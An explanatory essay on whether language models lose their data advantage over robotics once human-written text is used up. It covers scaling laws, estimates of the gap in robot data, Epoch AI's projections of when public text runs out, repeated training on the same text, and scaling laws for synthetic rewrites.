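# Does Running Out of Human Text End Language's Data Advantage over Physical Domains?

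## What was language's data advantage, and what would it mean to lose it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of existing writing. Much of that writing came from the web, where people had posted it for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers who want a machine to fold laundry or run a chemistry experiment have no comparable body of data, and people often cite this difference to explain why chatbots arrived before household robots. Developers of language models are now using up the remaining human-written text. Whether language then loses its lead over robotics and experimental science depends on what that lead consisted of.

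### How text becomes ability

The first stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, computes an error (the loss) and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already the right answer. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had no further training for tasks.

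*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measures the process in two small open models. Over about 300 billion tokens of training, the smaller model, with 160 million parameters, went from a perplexity of about 63,000 on held-out text to about 50. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict. The model's score on a grammar test, where guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.484 to 0.744 over the same training. The larger model, with 410 million parameters, reached 0.805.

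Researchers summarise such curves in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts the loss. The standard one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, reads:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because the next word is not always predictable. Researchers fit the positive constants A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs. A and B set the size of the penalties for a small model and a small dataset, and the exponents α and β set how fast those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

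Suppose β is 0.3, which is near the published fits for text. Ten times as much data then halves the last term, and a hundred times as much quarters it. The returns diminish but don't stop, which is why training sets have grown so large. Xiaomi pretrained its 2025 MiMo model on 25 trillion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. In this formula, running out of text means that D stops growing, so no increase in N can bring the loss below E + B/D^β. Developers still keep the data they have already collected, and much of the disagreement described below is about how useful that existing data will remain.

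Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempts (for a program, this might be a set of software tests), and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The data are now the model's own attempts, which somebody has to pay to generate. A model that never succeeds has nothing to repeat, so it needs some competence before it starts. Jason Wei writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful for reaching a "nonzero pass rate", after which a model does better learning from its own attempts. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes a physical experiment from almost a decade ago, in which a robot model needed 50 hours of trial and error to learn hammering, but about six hours when the researchers first gave it 25 human demonstrations.

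### Stock and flow

A stock is data that already exists, while a flow is data that someone must still produce, at a cost. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026), a paper on robot learning, draws nearly the same contrast. Developers could make language models general at low cost because people had already produced text, code and books for other purposes. Robot data does not exist until a robot or a simulator runs.

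*From Tokens to States* (2026) describes a robot record as a triple: an observation, an action, and the observation that followed. Ordinary web data lacks the action, which is the exact command sent to the motors. Nie and colleagues add that physical conditions multiply. Ten object positions, ten camera angles and ten materials make a thousand combinations, and seeing each position, angle and material once does not cover them. Experimental science has a similar difficulty, because nobody can look up how a new compound behaves until someone has made and measured it.

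### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known attempt to quantify language's data advantage over robotics is *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley (Goldberg, 2025). Goldberg converts both kinds of data into time. For language, he estimates how long a person would need to read or view the text and images used to train a contemporary vision-language model, which accepts both. For robots, he counts hours of teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine while it records its own movements. He credits the conversion to Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

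Goldberg gives his inputs in A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), an interview with a robotics trade association. He puts the data behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, at 1.2 billion hours of reading, and Physical Intelligence's robot data at 10,000 hours, which he treats as one year. At that rate, the reading would take 120,000 years. A calendar year has only 8,760 hours, which raises the figure to about 137,000 years, but both are "on the order of 100,000."

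A rough check from text alone supports the figure. Fifteen trillion tokens at 0.75 words each make 11.25 trillion words. At 233 words a minute, that is about 805 million hours, or 92,000 years nonstop.

Robot datasets have grown since Goldberg's estimate. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives reported totals of 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data for recent leading systems, and a claim of "tens of thousands" for one of them. The title of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) cites over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, but these come from handheld grippers and not from robots at work, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi Robotics 1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. If all of those hours count as robot data, Goldberg's ratio falls to 12,000.

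Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of data from machines that sorted over 100 million packages. The company kept these records partly for maintenance and only later saw their value for training. They are about as close as robotics has come to the web's accidental archive, and they suggest that physical work can produce cheap data as a by-product, as writing did. But the records cover package handling, and a general-purpose robot needs more varied data. Goldberg notes that most industrial robots repeat a few movements and that their owners save little of the data. Robots whose ordinary work was varied enough to supply that data would already have to be general-purpose.

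A larger problem is that the size of the gap depends on the unit. *RoboHarness* (2026) reports about 16,000 hours of robot data and 1.4 trillion tokens consumed in pretraining for a robot model called LingBot-VA. A language model with 15 trillion tokens has about 50,000 times as much data measured in hours, but about 11 times as much measured in tokens.

| Unit of comparison | Language | Robots | Ratio |
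| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours, with Goldberg's inputs | 1.2 billion | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Hours, 15 trillion tokens against LingBot-VA | 805 million | 16,000 | about 50,000 |
| Text tokens against action-paired samples, in *From Tokens to States* | 10 trillion | 1 billion | about 10,000 |
| Tokens consumed in training, LingBot-VA | 15 trillion | 1.4 trillion | about 11 |

A person reads about five tokens a second. LingBot-VA's training used some 24,000 tokens for every second of recording, but many of those must add almost no information, since one video frame of a table looks much like the next. The count may also include repeated passes over the same recordings. Neither reading time nor the raw token count therefore measures how much information the data contains.

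*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, shows how widely estimates of the time needed to collect robot data can vary. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens and assumes that a robot yields one valuable token per frame at ten frames a second. One robot running day and night would need about 6,300 years (the post prints 6,377, a small slip), which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for idle and useless time. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video, and arrives at 0.7 years. The last step looks too generous, because ten simulated years and ten video years for each robot year make 21 years of data, not 100. On that count the project would take a little over three years rather than millennia, provided that simulation and video can stand in for robot experience, which the post itself treats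 as an assumption.

None of these ratios measures how much data a robot needs. Using the language figure as a target assumes that competence requires as much data as language models consumed, but people become competent with far less. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person hears and reads around 200 million tokens by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model, and notes that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Children also learn by seeing, touching and getting answers, so *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own similar comparison as only illustrative. The amount of data needed evidently depends on the learner and what it already knows.

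Expectations differ about how much data robots will need. CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, a University of California summary of Goldberg's argument, says researchers expect complex three-dimensional tasks to need much more data than a chatbot needed for language. Eric Jang argues on his own site that a model can learn broadly from other material and then acquire control from a small amount of real robot data. Goldberg called his own comparison "somewhat naive" in the A3 interview and said he does not believe robots will take 100,000 years. He would shorten the wait by combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots can start doing useful work and recording data sooner. His number fairly illustrates how unequal the starting positions were, but it has little value as a forecast.

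### Two views of what comes next

According to the convergence view, language's data advantage stops mattering once the text is used up, because new training data then costs a similar amount in every domain. A developer who wants a better coding model must commission tasks, build software in which the model can attempt them, and pay for the attempts. The developer has to keep producing data, which is closer to a roboticist's position than to downloading the web.

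Well-known researchers have argued for parts of this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data" in a conference talk in December 2024, meaning that the supply of text for pretraining had stopped growing. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". They also write that knowledge from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

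The scaling law also lends the view some support. With β at 0.3, doubling the data removes about 19 percent of the data term, whatever the starting point. Doubling takes another 16,000 hours for LingBot-VA and another 15 trillion tokens for a language model. The domain with less data can double it more easily, and would get the same proportional reduction if robot learning follows a curve of the same shape. The formula was fitted to text, so it doesn't guarantee that.

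Equal cost across domains is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from anything these three argue about where further progress will come from. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, while an experiment may need a laboratory, so costs could differ widely even among the few domains Silver and Sutton list. The strong form of convergence is a useful hypothesis to test, but no one appears to defend it.

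The head-start view accepts that new data will cost money in every domain, but holds that language stays ahead because its base model makes each new attempt worth more. In *The Second Half*, an essay on the direction of AI research, Shunyu Yao says that RL "finally generalizes", with one recipe using language and reasoning to cover software engineering, mathematics and creative writing. He lists massive language pretraining among the ingredients. He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, which are what the learner knows before its first attempt. Text gave language models strong priors for tasks in words and code, while robots had no source of that size for priors about grip and friction. Yao is explaining why RL began to work, though, and the claim that language has a lasting lead over robotics is an inference from his account that he does not draw himself.

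The two views differ on whether developers will always need human data or can eventually do without it. Go is a precedent for doing without it. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level in 2017 from self-play alone. But Go has exact rules and a computer can easily play millions of games, which makes it unlike most tasks in an office or a kitchen.

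### Three senses of advantage

"Advantage" has so far meant several things, and language could lose one of them while keeping others. One is having more usable data now. The word "usable" matters because Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing hands at work, but none of it comes with motor commands. When new text runs out, language keeps its existing lead in usable data, and only growth in physical data can reduce it.

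A data advantage can also mean paying less for the next unit of data. Running out of human text does affect this advantage, because language developers lose their nearly free supply. The relevant comparison is then between, say, the cost of a scored attempt at a programming task and that of a scored attempt at loading a dishwasher, along with what a model learns from each.

Web data can also help in other domains. Physical Intelligence built its robot controller π0 on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model so that the controller would inherit what such models learn from the web. The company notes that these models output only language tokens, so it had to adapt the model to move a robot arm. Nie and colleagues similarly argue that web pretraining helps a robot interpret an instruction or recognise an object, but does not by itself supply the geometry and contact information that reliable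 movement requires.

As text becomes more useful for training robots, the existing stock of text becomes more valuable but gives language less of a lead, because the people building robots can start from it too.

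## How close is human-written text to running out?

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the stock of usable public text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They projected that if trends continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, and some of the assumptions behind the forecast can now be checked.

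### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Nobody has counted the text on the web, so the researchers estimated the amount by multiplication. They explain the method in a longer paper of the same title. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first posted that paper with a much lower estimate, then revised it.

The researchers estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. These inputs are uncertain, especially the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The researchers therefore ran a simulation that drew each input from its plausible range. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

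Much of that text is of little use for training. In one experiment that the paper relies on, researchers filtered a web crawl down to 20 percent and then got their best model by discarding half of what was left. From this and similar results, Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text once they have removed duplicates. Twenty percent of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion.

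The last step raises the figure again by counting repeated training on the same text. Earlier work suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth between 3 and 15 times its size. The researchers capped this multiplier at five, because reaching 15 would take far more passes through the data than developers normally make. A multiplier of three raises the figure from 100 trillion to 300 trillion. Their simulation used ranges where this sketch uses round numbers, but the sketch shows that about a third of the total is distinct text and the rest is credit for repetition.

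### When training sets would catch up

Among about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew roughly 2.4-fold a year. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and at that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. Chips and electricity might not keep up, so Villalobos and colleagues gave half the weight to a second projection, in which datasets grow only as fast as computing budgets allow. In the combined projection, the median date for reaching the limit is 2028. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, put the growth in data requirements at about tenfold every three years and judged that there was probably enough data until 2030.

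Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, having trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If the largest training set grew 2.5-fold a year from there, it would reach 37.5 trillion tokens after one year, 94 trillion after two and 234 trillion after three. It would exceed a stock of 300 trillion tokens after about 3.3 years, in the summer of 2027. A stock of 100 trillion would last until the middle of 2026 and a stock of 1,000 trillion until late 2028, so a tenfold uncertainty about the amount of text shifts the date by only about two and a half years.

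For the first year, the disclosed training sets roughly kept that pace. In April 2025 Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba soon afterwards reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Both figures overstate the growth in human text, since Meta's total includes images and Alibaba's includes synthetic data. Xiaomi's MiMo, at 25 trillion, was well below that pace. To keep up, the largest set would have had to reach about 150 trillion tokens by October 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any set did, because some leading developers don't disclose the size of theirs. Villalobos and colleagues had already left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data for that reason.

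The forecast also depends on how developers divide training compute between parameters and text. The usual rule for getting the best model from a given amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. But a smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer who expects many users may "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text. Overtraining by a factor of five means using 100 tokens per parameter, which requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much data for the same training compute. In Epoch's projections, this moves full use of the available text forward to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much data and moves it forward to 2025.

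*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) has since collected the ratios for 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median is 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. These are 52 and about 10 times the usual rule, so a factor of five was too low for most models. It may still be reasonable for the largest ones, which matter most to the forecast, because overtraining them costs so much. The extreme scenario did not happen among disclosed models, because the largest of these training sets was still less than a seventh of the estimated stock at the end of 2025.

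### Ten trillion or 300 trillion?

The second edition of the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a much smaller figure of approximately 10^13 (10 trillion) tokens for the high-quality text on the public internet, "with models already training on datasets approaching this limit". Taken literally, this is odd, since Llama 3 had trained on more than 10 trillion tokens nearly two years earlier.

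Most of the discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of high-quality data. Epoch's own 2022 estimate was also about 10 trillion tokens, based on the assumption that high-quality data was a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. Villalobos and colleagues say they revised it partly because carefully filtered web text was found to train better models than curated collections do. There is far more of this text, so the change multiplied the estimate by five. Allowing for repeated training on the same text multiplied it again by two to five, giving 100 to 250 trillion tokens, which is close to the current central figure. The safety report's number matches the older estimate and may reflect a similarly strict standard.

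| What the estimate counts | Tokens | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality public text, Bengio and colleagues | about 10 trillion | not given |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, unfiltered | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Public text after the quality discount and repetition credit | 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
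| Whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

The smaller figure indicates that the best text is already scarce. Epoch's larger figure is a better guide to when training sets must stop growing, because developers already train on filtered web text. However, the larger figure depends heavily on how useful it is to train on the same text more than once.

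### What repeating text adds

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues gave the standard account of repetition in 2023. They found that training on the same text for up to about four passes was nearly as good as training on that much new text, and they fitted a formula for how the value declines after that. In the notation of Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, slightly simplified, it reads:

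D_eff = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. D_eff is the amount of new text that would have had the same effect, and R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R\* is 15, D_eff is 3.7U after four passes (R = 3) and 14.9U after forty, and it can never exceed 16U.

Later experiments support the optimistic part of this, at least for the first few passes. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only new text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after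 about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues similarly found that four passes were worth 3.0 to 3.9 passes of new text for a model with 134 million parameters. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tested repetition with much more text. A model trained on 200 billion tokens seen twice performed almost identically to one trained on 400 billion distinct tokens.

A shortage of distinct text relative to model size may explain an apparent counterexample in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025). Its model had 8 billion parameters and made four passes through 10 billion tokens, or 1.25 distinct tokens per parameter, and its scores levelled off or rose only slowly. Chai and Xiong found repetition most harmful when distinct text is scarce relative to model size. In their runs on a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model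 with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer who responds to a shortage of text by building a bigger model therefore gains less from repetition.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied the mix of new and repeated text within a subject's share of the training data. Repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics. Two passes through the Wikipedia text did little harm, but heavier repetition made the model clearly worse. A single adjustment for repetition, applied to the whole web, averages over these differences.

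### Fixed text and ample computation

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on unseen text rises. Muennighoff's formula doesn't capture this effect, called overfitting, because it implies that an extra pass never does harm. Researchers have since studied how far careful training can prevent overfitting when text is scarce but computation is plentiful.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. They fixed the text at 200 million tokens and varied everything else. Under the usual settings, training for too many passes over the text or using too many parameters raised the loss; a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

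The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.34, and tuning the individual models for averaging lowered it to 3.27. The researchers estimate that with unlimited models of unlimited size, this approach would do as well on 200 million tokens as the usual recipe could on 5.17 times as many.

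No one can build that limiting case, and the corpus was 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's. But some of the gain is available at ordinary sizes. When Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83 percent of the group's improvement. In another test, they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, and their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard method did with 73 billion.

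Lovelace and colleagues built overfitting into the scaling law itself. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the standard law, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The fourth is a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes and with parameters per distinct token. P is a fitted constant. A fuller version of the law gives larger models and fewer passes than Muennighoff's formula does. In one test with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the fuller version gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a lower perplexity, 17.73 against 19.34. Strong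 weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 percent.

The law has a problem at large compute budgets, as *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) points out. When the text is fixed, a developer can use extra computation only for more parameters or more passes. Both increase the penalty, which eventually outweighs the gain. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this limit comes partly from the training settings. They retuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay together for each model size, and loss kept falling. Lovelace and colleagues compared only four strengths of weight decay and left the other settings unchanged.

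Hiding part of the input also helps. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on both the original text and copies with random tokens masked. Adding the masked copies to training that already used strong weight decay lowered the loss at every size, a gain they judge equivalent to about 1.3 times as much distinct text. They also found that the harm from limited text grows with model size. The standard law doesn't account for this, because its data term doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

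If training sets had to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a gain equivalent to 5.17 times as much data would cover about 21 months of growth, and one equivalent to 1.3 times as much would cover about three and a half months. One such improvement would postpone the limit, but replacing the old growth in text would take a comparable improvement every year or two, and each would have to work at a scale thousands of times larger than these experiments.

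### Private text and closed websites

Much human writing has never been on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Adding both to the upper estimate for the indexed web would give about 3 quadrillion tokens, but would delay full use of the text by only about a year and a half. The researchers doubt that developers will get even that much. Training on private messages would seriously violate their writers' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media text is also of lower average quality and is split among competing companies.

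Paying people to write more would be very expensive. In the same paper's example, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Meanwhile, some public text is becoming harder to collect. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to say which automated programs may fetch their pages. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a widely used web dataset. They found that in a single year, new restrictions had put about 5 percent of C4's tokens off limits, including about 28 percent of the tokens from its most important, actively maintained sources. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, so these percentages reflect what site owners want more than what developers collect. Still, Epoch's calculation doesn't subtract restricted text,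 and the sites with the most valuable text seem to be the most likely to restrict access.

Closures mainly affect future collection. A developer that already has a copy of a site usually keeps it, unless a court or a contract requires otherwise. A newcomer has to rely on public archives or pay for a licence.

### A stock that training does not use up

In the talk where he spoke of peak data, Sutskever also compared data to fossil fuel. Both are in limited supply, but training on a page doesn't use it up. After developers run out of large bodies of unused text, they can still train every new model on all the old text, using more computation and better methods, or on versions of it rewritten by another model.

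New writing will also keep arriving, but slowly. If the indexed web grows by 3 percent a year, it gains about 15 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 3 trillion would survive filtering. Language models will have written some of those. This is very little compared with a training set of 40 trillion tokens that is supposed to grow 2.5-fold a year.

Under the standard scaling law, with β at 0.3, going from 40 trillion to 300 trillion tokens of existing text removes about 45 percent of the data term. After that, developers can still train larger models on the same text. In a simple calculation, Villalobos and colleagues held the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and let only the model grow. The improvement levelled off at about what a hundredfold increase in computation would give under normal scaling. Running out of new text would therefore slow progress from pretraining gradually, over several generations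 of models.

### Progress while text grew scarce

Progress in AI capabilities has not visibly slowed so far. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's September 2026 analysis. In an earlier Epoch analysis, with data up to December 2025, the best score had grown about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

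This does not show that text was plentiful. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, though larger pretraining runs still help. Strong gains from those techniques could hide weaker gains from pretraining, and so could more efficient methods. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. To isolate the effect of text, someone would have to train two frontier models that differ only in their amount of human writing, with one using several times as much as the other, and that much unused writing may no longer exist. If Epoch's median date of 2028 is about right, unused text also remained available throughout the period, so the index does not yet cover what happens without it.

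Both the convergence view and the head-start view would predict steady progress. Developers may have kept up the pace by paying for new data, or the old text may have made each new piece of data more useful. An index of results cannot distinguish these explanations because it leaves out what developers spent.

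## How far can existing text be stretched with synthetic data?

When new text runs short, developers can have a language model rewrite the text they already have. A rewrite states the same content in different words or another form, so a model can keep learning from rewrites for longer than from repeats of the original. Developers already do this on a large scale. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) counts 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens among the 6.3 trillion in Nemotron-CC, a training set from NVIDIA.

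### From a document to its rewrites

Software gives a language model, the rewriter, a human-written document and an instruction, then saves the output as a new document. Tramel, a researcher at NVIDIA, gives an example that keeps the facts but changes the wording. The source puts California's electricity generation in 2019 at about 285 TWh, with solar power contributing nearly a fifth. In the rewrite, the state's grid produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours that year, and solar supplied close to 20 percent.

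An instruction can also change the form of the text. FinePhrase, a public collection of rewrites, contains web pages turned into mathematical expositions, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. The rewriter's output is partly random, so one page can yield many different rewrites. Training software then mixes the rewrites with the originals in a fixed proportion. Variety helps, since the developers of the Kimi K2 model, cited by Tramel, found that ten rewrites used once each in training worked at least as well as one rewrite used ten times.

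A developer can instead ask a model to write text without a source document, such as a textbook chapter on a given subject. Microsoft's early Phi models relied heavily on such text. The facts then have to come from the generating model's parameters, so anything it never learned, or learned badly, will be missing or wrong. The developer also has to choose the subjects, whereas the web already covers an enormous range of them.

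*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared training on unfiltered web pages, rewrites of those pages, and textbook chapters generated only from topics drawn from the web. The comparison covered more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web pages. Textbooks alone did clearly worse, and a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web pages only after about 20 billion tokens. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text, which suggests that rewriting is a fairly easy task.

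### What a rewritten token costs

The fullest treatment of rewriting so far is by Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, published in October. They include the computation that the rewriter uses, which earlier scaling studies had left out:

C = 6ND + 4N_rRD

C is the total number of arithmetic operations. N and D are as before, for the model being trained (the target). N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. (In the repetition formulas above, R counted extra passes.)

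Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Rewriting only requires predictions, so it takes two operations per parameter for each token read and each token written. If the rewrite is as long as its source, a rewriter with N_r parameters uses 4N_r operations per rewritten token.

When the rewriter and the target model each have N parameters, a rewritten token takes 10N operations (4N to generate and 6N to train on), compared with 6N for a human-written one. A rewriter much smaller than the target adds little compute. With 1.7 billion parameters in the rewriter and 22 billion in the target, generation takes 6.8 billion operations per token and training takes 132 billion, so each rewritten token takes about 5 percent more compute than a human-written one. If rewrites make up 32 percent of the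 training tokens, the whole run takes about 1.7 percent more. A rewriter with 12 billion parameters and a target with 8 billion would double the compute for each rewritten token.

The formula leaves out the cost of training the rewriter. That is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, although someone still paid to train it.

Tramel also estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator costs about $14 to $35 per billion tokens on NVIDIA's H100 chips. He expects $0.75 to $3.70 on the newer B200, if renting a chip costs the same per hour. At the H100 price, a rewriter could match a year's output from the ten million typists in Villalobos and colleagues' example for $1.3 million to $3.3 million, instead of hundreds of billions of dollars. But the rewriter would start from existing text, while the typists could write down things that nobody had written before.

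### A scaling law for rewrites

Roberts and colleagues add two terms to the standard scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

E(R) replaces the constant E and depends on the share of rewrites:

E(R) = E₀ − λ_n log(1 − (1 − ρ_n)R) − λ_s log(ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s)R)

The idea is that some of the test text resembles the human-written corpus, while some is closer to the rewrites. The constants λ_n and λ_s measure the sizes of these two parts, and ρ_n and ρ_s measure how well the other kind of training text covers each part. Raising R weakens the model on the first part and strengthens it on the second, so the best share of rewrites usually lies between zero and one. When ρ_n and ρ_s are close to zero, as in the main fit, that share is roughly λ_s/(λ_n + λ_s), or about 0.32 with the fitted values of 0.011 for λ_s and 0.024 for λ_n.

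The other new term is Lovelace and colleagues' penalty for repeating human text, adjusted for rewrites:

F = P(1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

T is the number of distinct human-written tokens, so (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes through them. P and s are fitted constants, and the factor (1 − R)^s reduces the penalty when rewrites separate the repeats.

The law assumes that rewrites change the loss a model would eventually reach, but not how quickly it gets there as N and D grow. The experiments with plentiful text fit this assumption well, since the gain from a given share of rewrites was about the same at every compute budget across a 3,333-fold range.

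### Results with plentiful human text

Roberts and colleagues trained many small models on mixtures of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational pages, and FinePhrase rewrites of it, with the share of rewrites ranging from 0 to 100 percent. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small public model trained on 11 trillion tokens, wrote the rewrites. The team then fitted the law to the results and used it to predict the best share of rewrites at larger budgets. The predicted share rose from under 10 percent at 3×10^18 operations to 32 percent at 10^22.

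In this setting, the best share rises with the compute budget only because generating rewrites takes computation. If it took none, the law's best share would be about a third at every budget. At small budgets, the rewriter is large compared with the target model, so generation uses computation that would be better used for training.

The researchers then trained four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each, varying only the share of rewrites. The scores for general text, mathematics and code are in bits per byte, a form of loss, so lower is better. The general text score is an average across 16 sources in the Paloma collection, which range from Wikipedia to social media and program code.

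| Model | General text | Mathematics | Code | Question-answering accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% rewrites | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| The rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

The predicted share gave the best general score of the four, which was within about 1 percent of the forecast. This is good evidence for the law, since the forecast was for a budget 33 times the largest one used to fit the law.

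The model with 32 percent rewrites also beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training computation. This shows that a model can learn from rewrites without being limited to the rewriter's level, but two facts weaken the result. The model with no rewrites already beat the rewriter on six sources. The rewriter had also lost some skill at predicting ordinary text when its developers trained it to follow instructions, and the version from before that step beats the model with 32 percent rewrites on 13 of the 16.

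Program code accounts for a third of the improvement in the general score. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, which FineWeb-Edu largely lacks, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned from them. The improvement on Wikipedia text was only 0.010, and accuracy on the question-answering tests barely changed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from filling gaps in FineWeb-Edu's narrow coverage.

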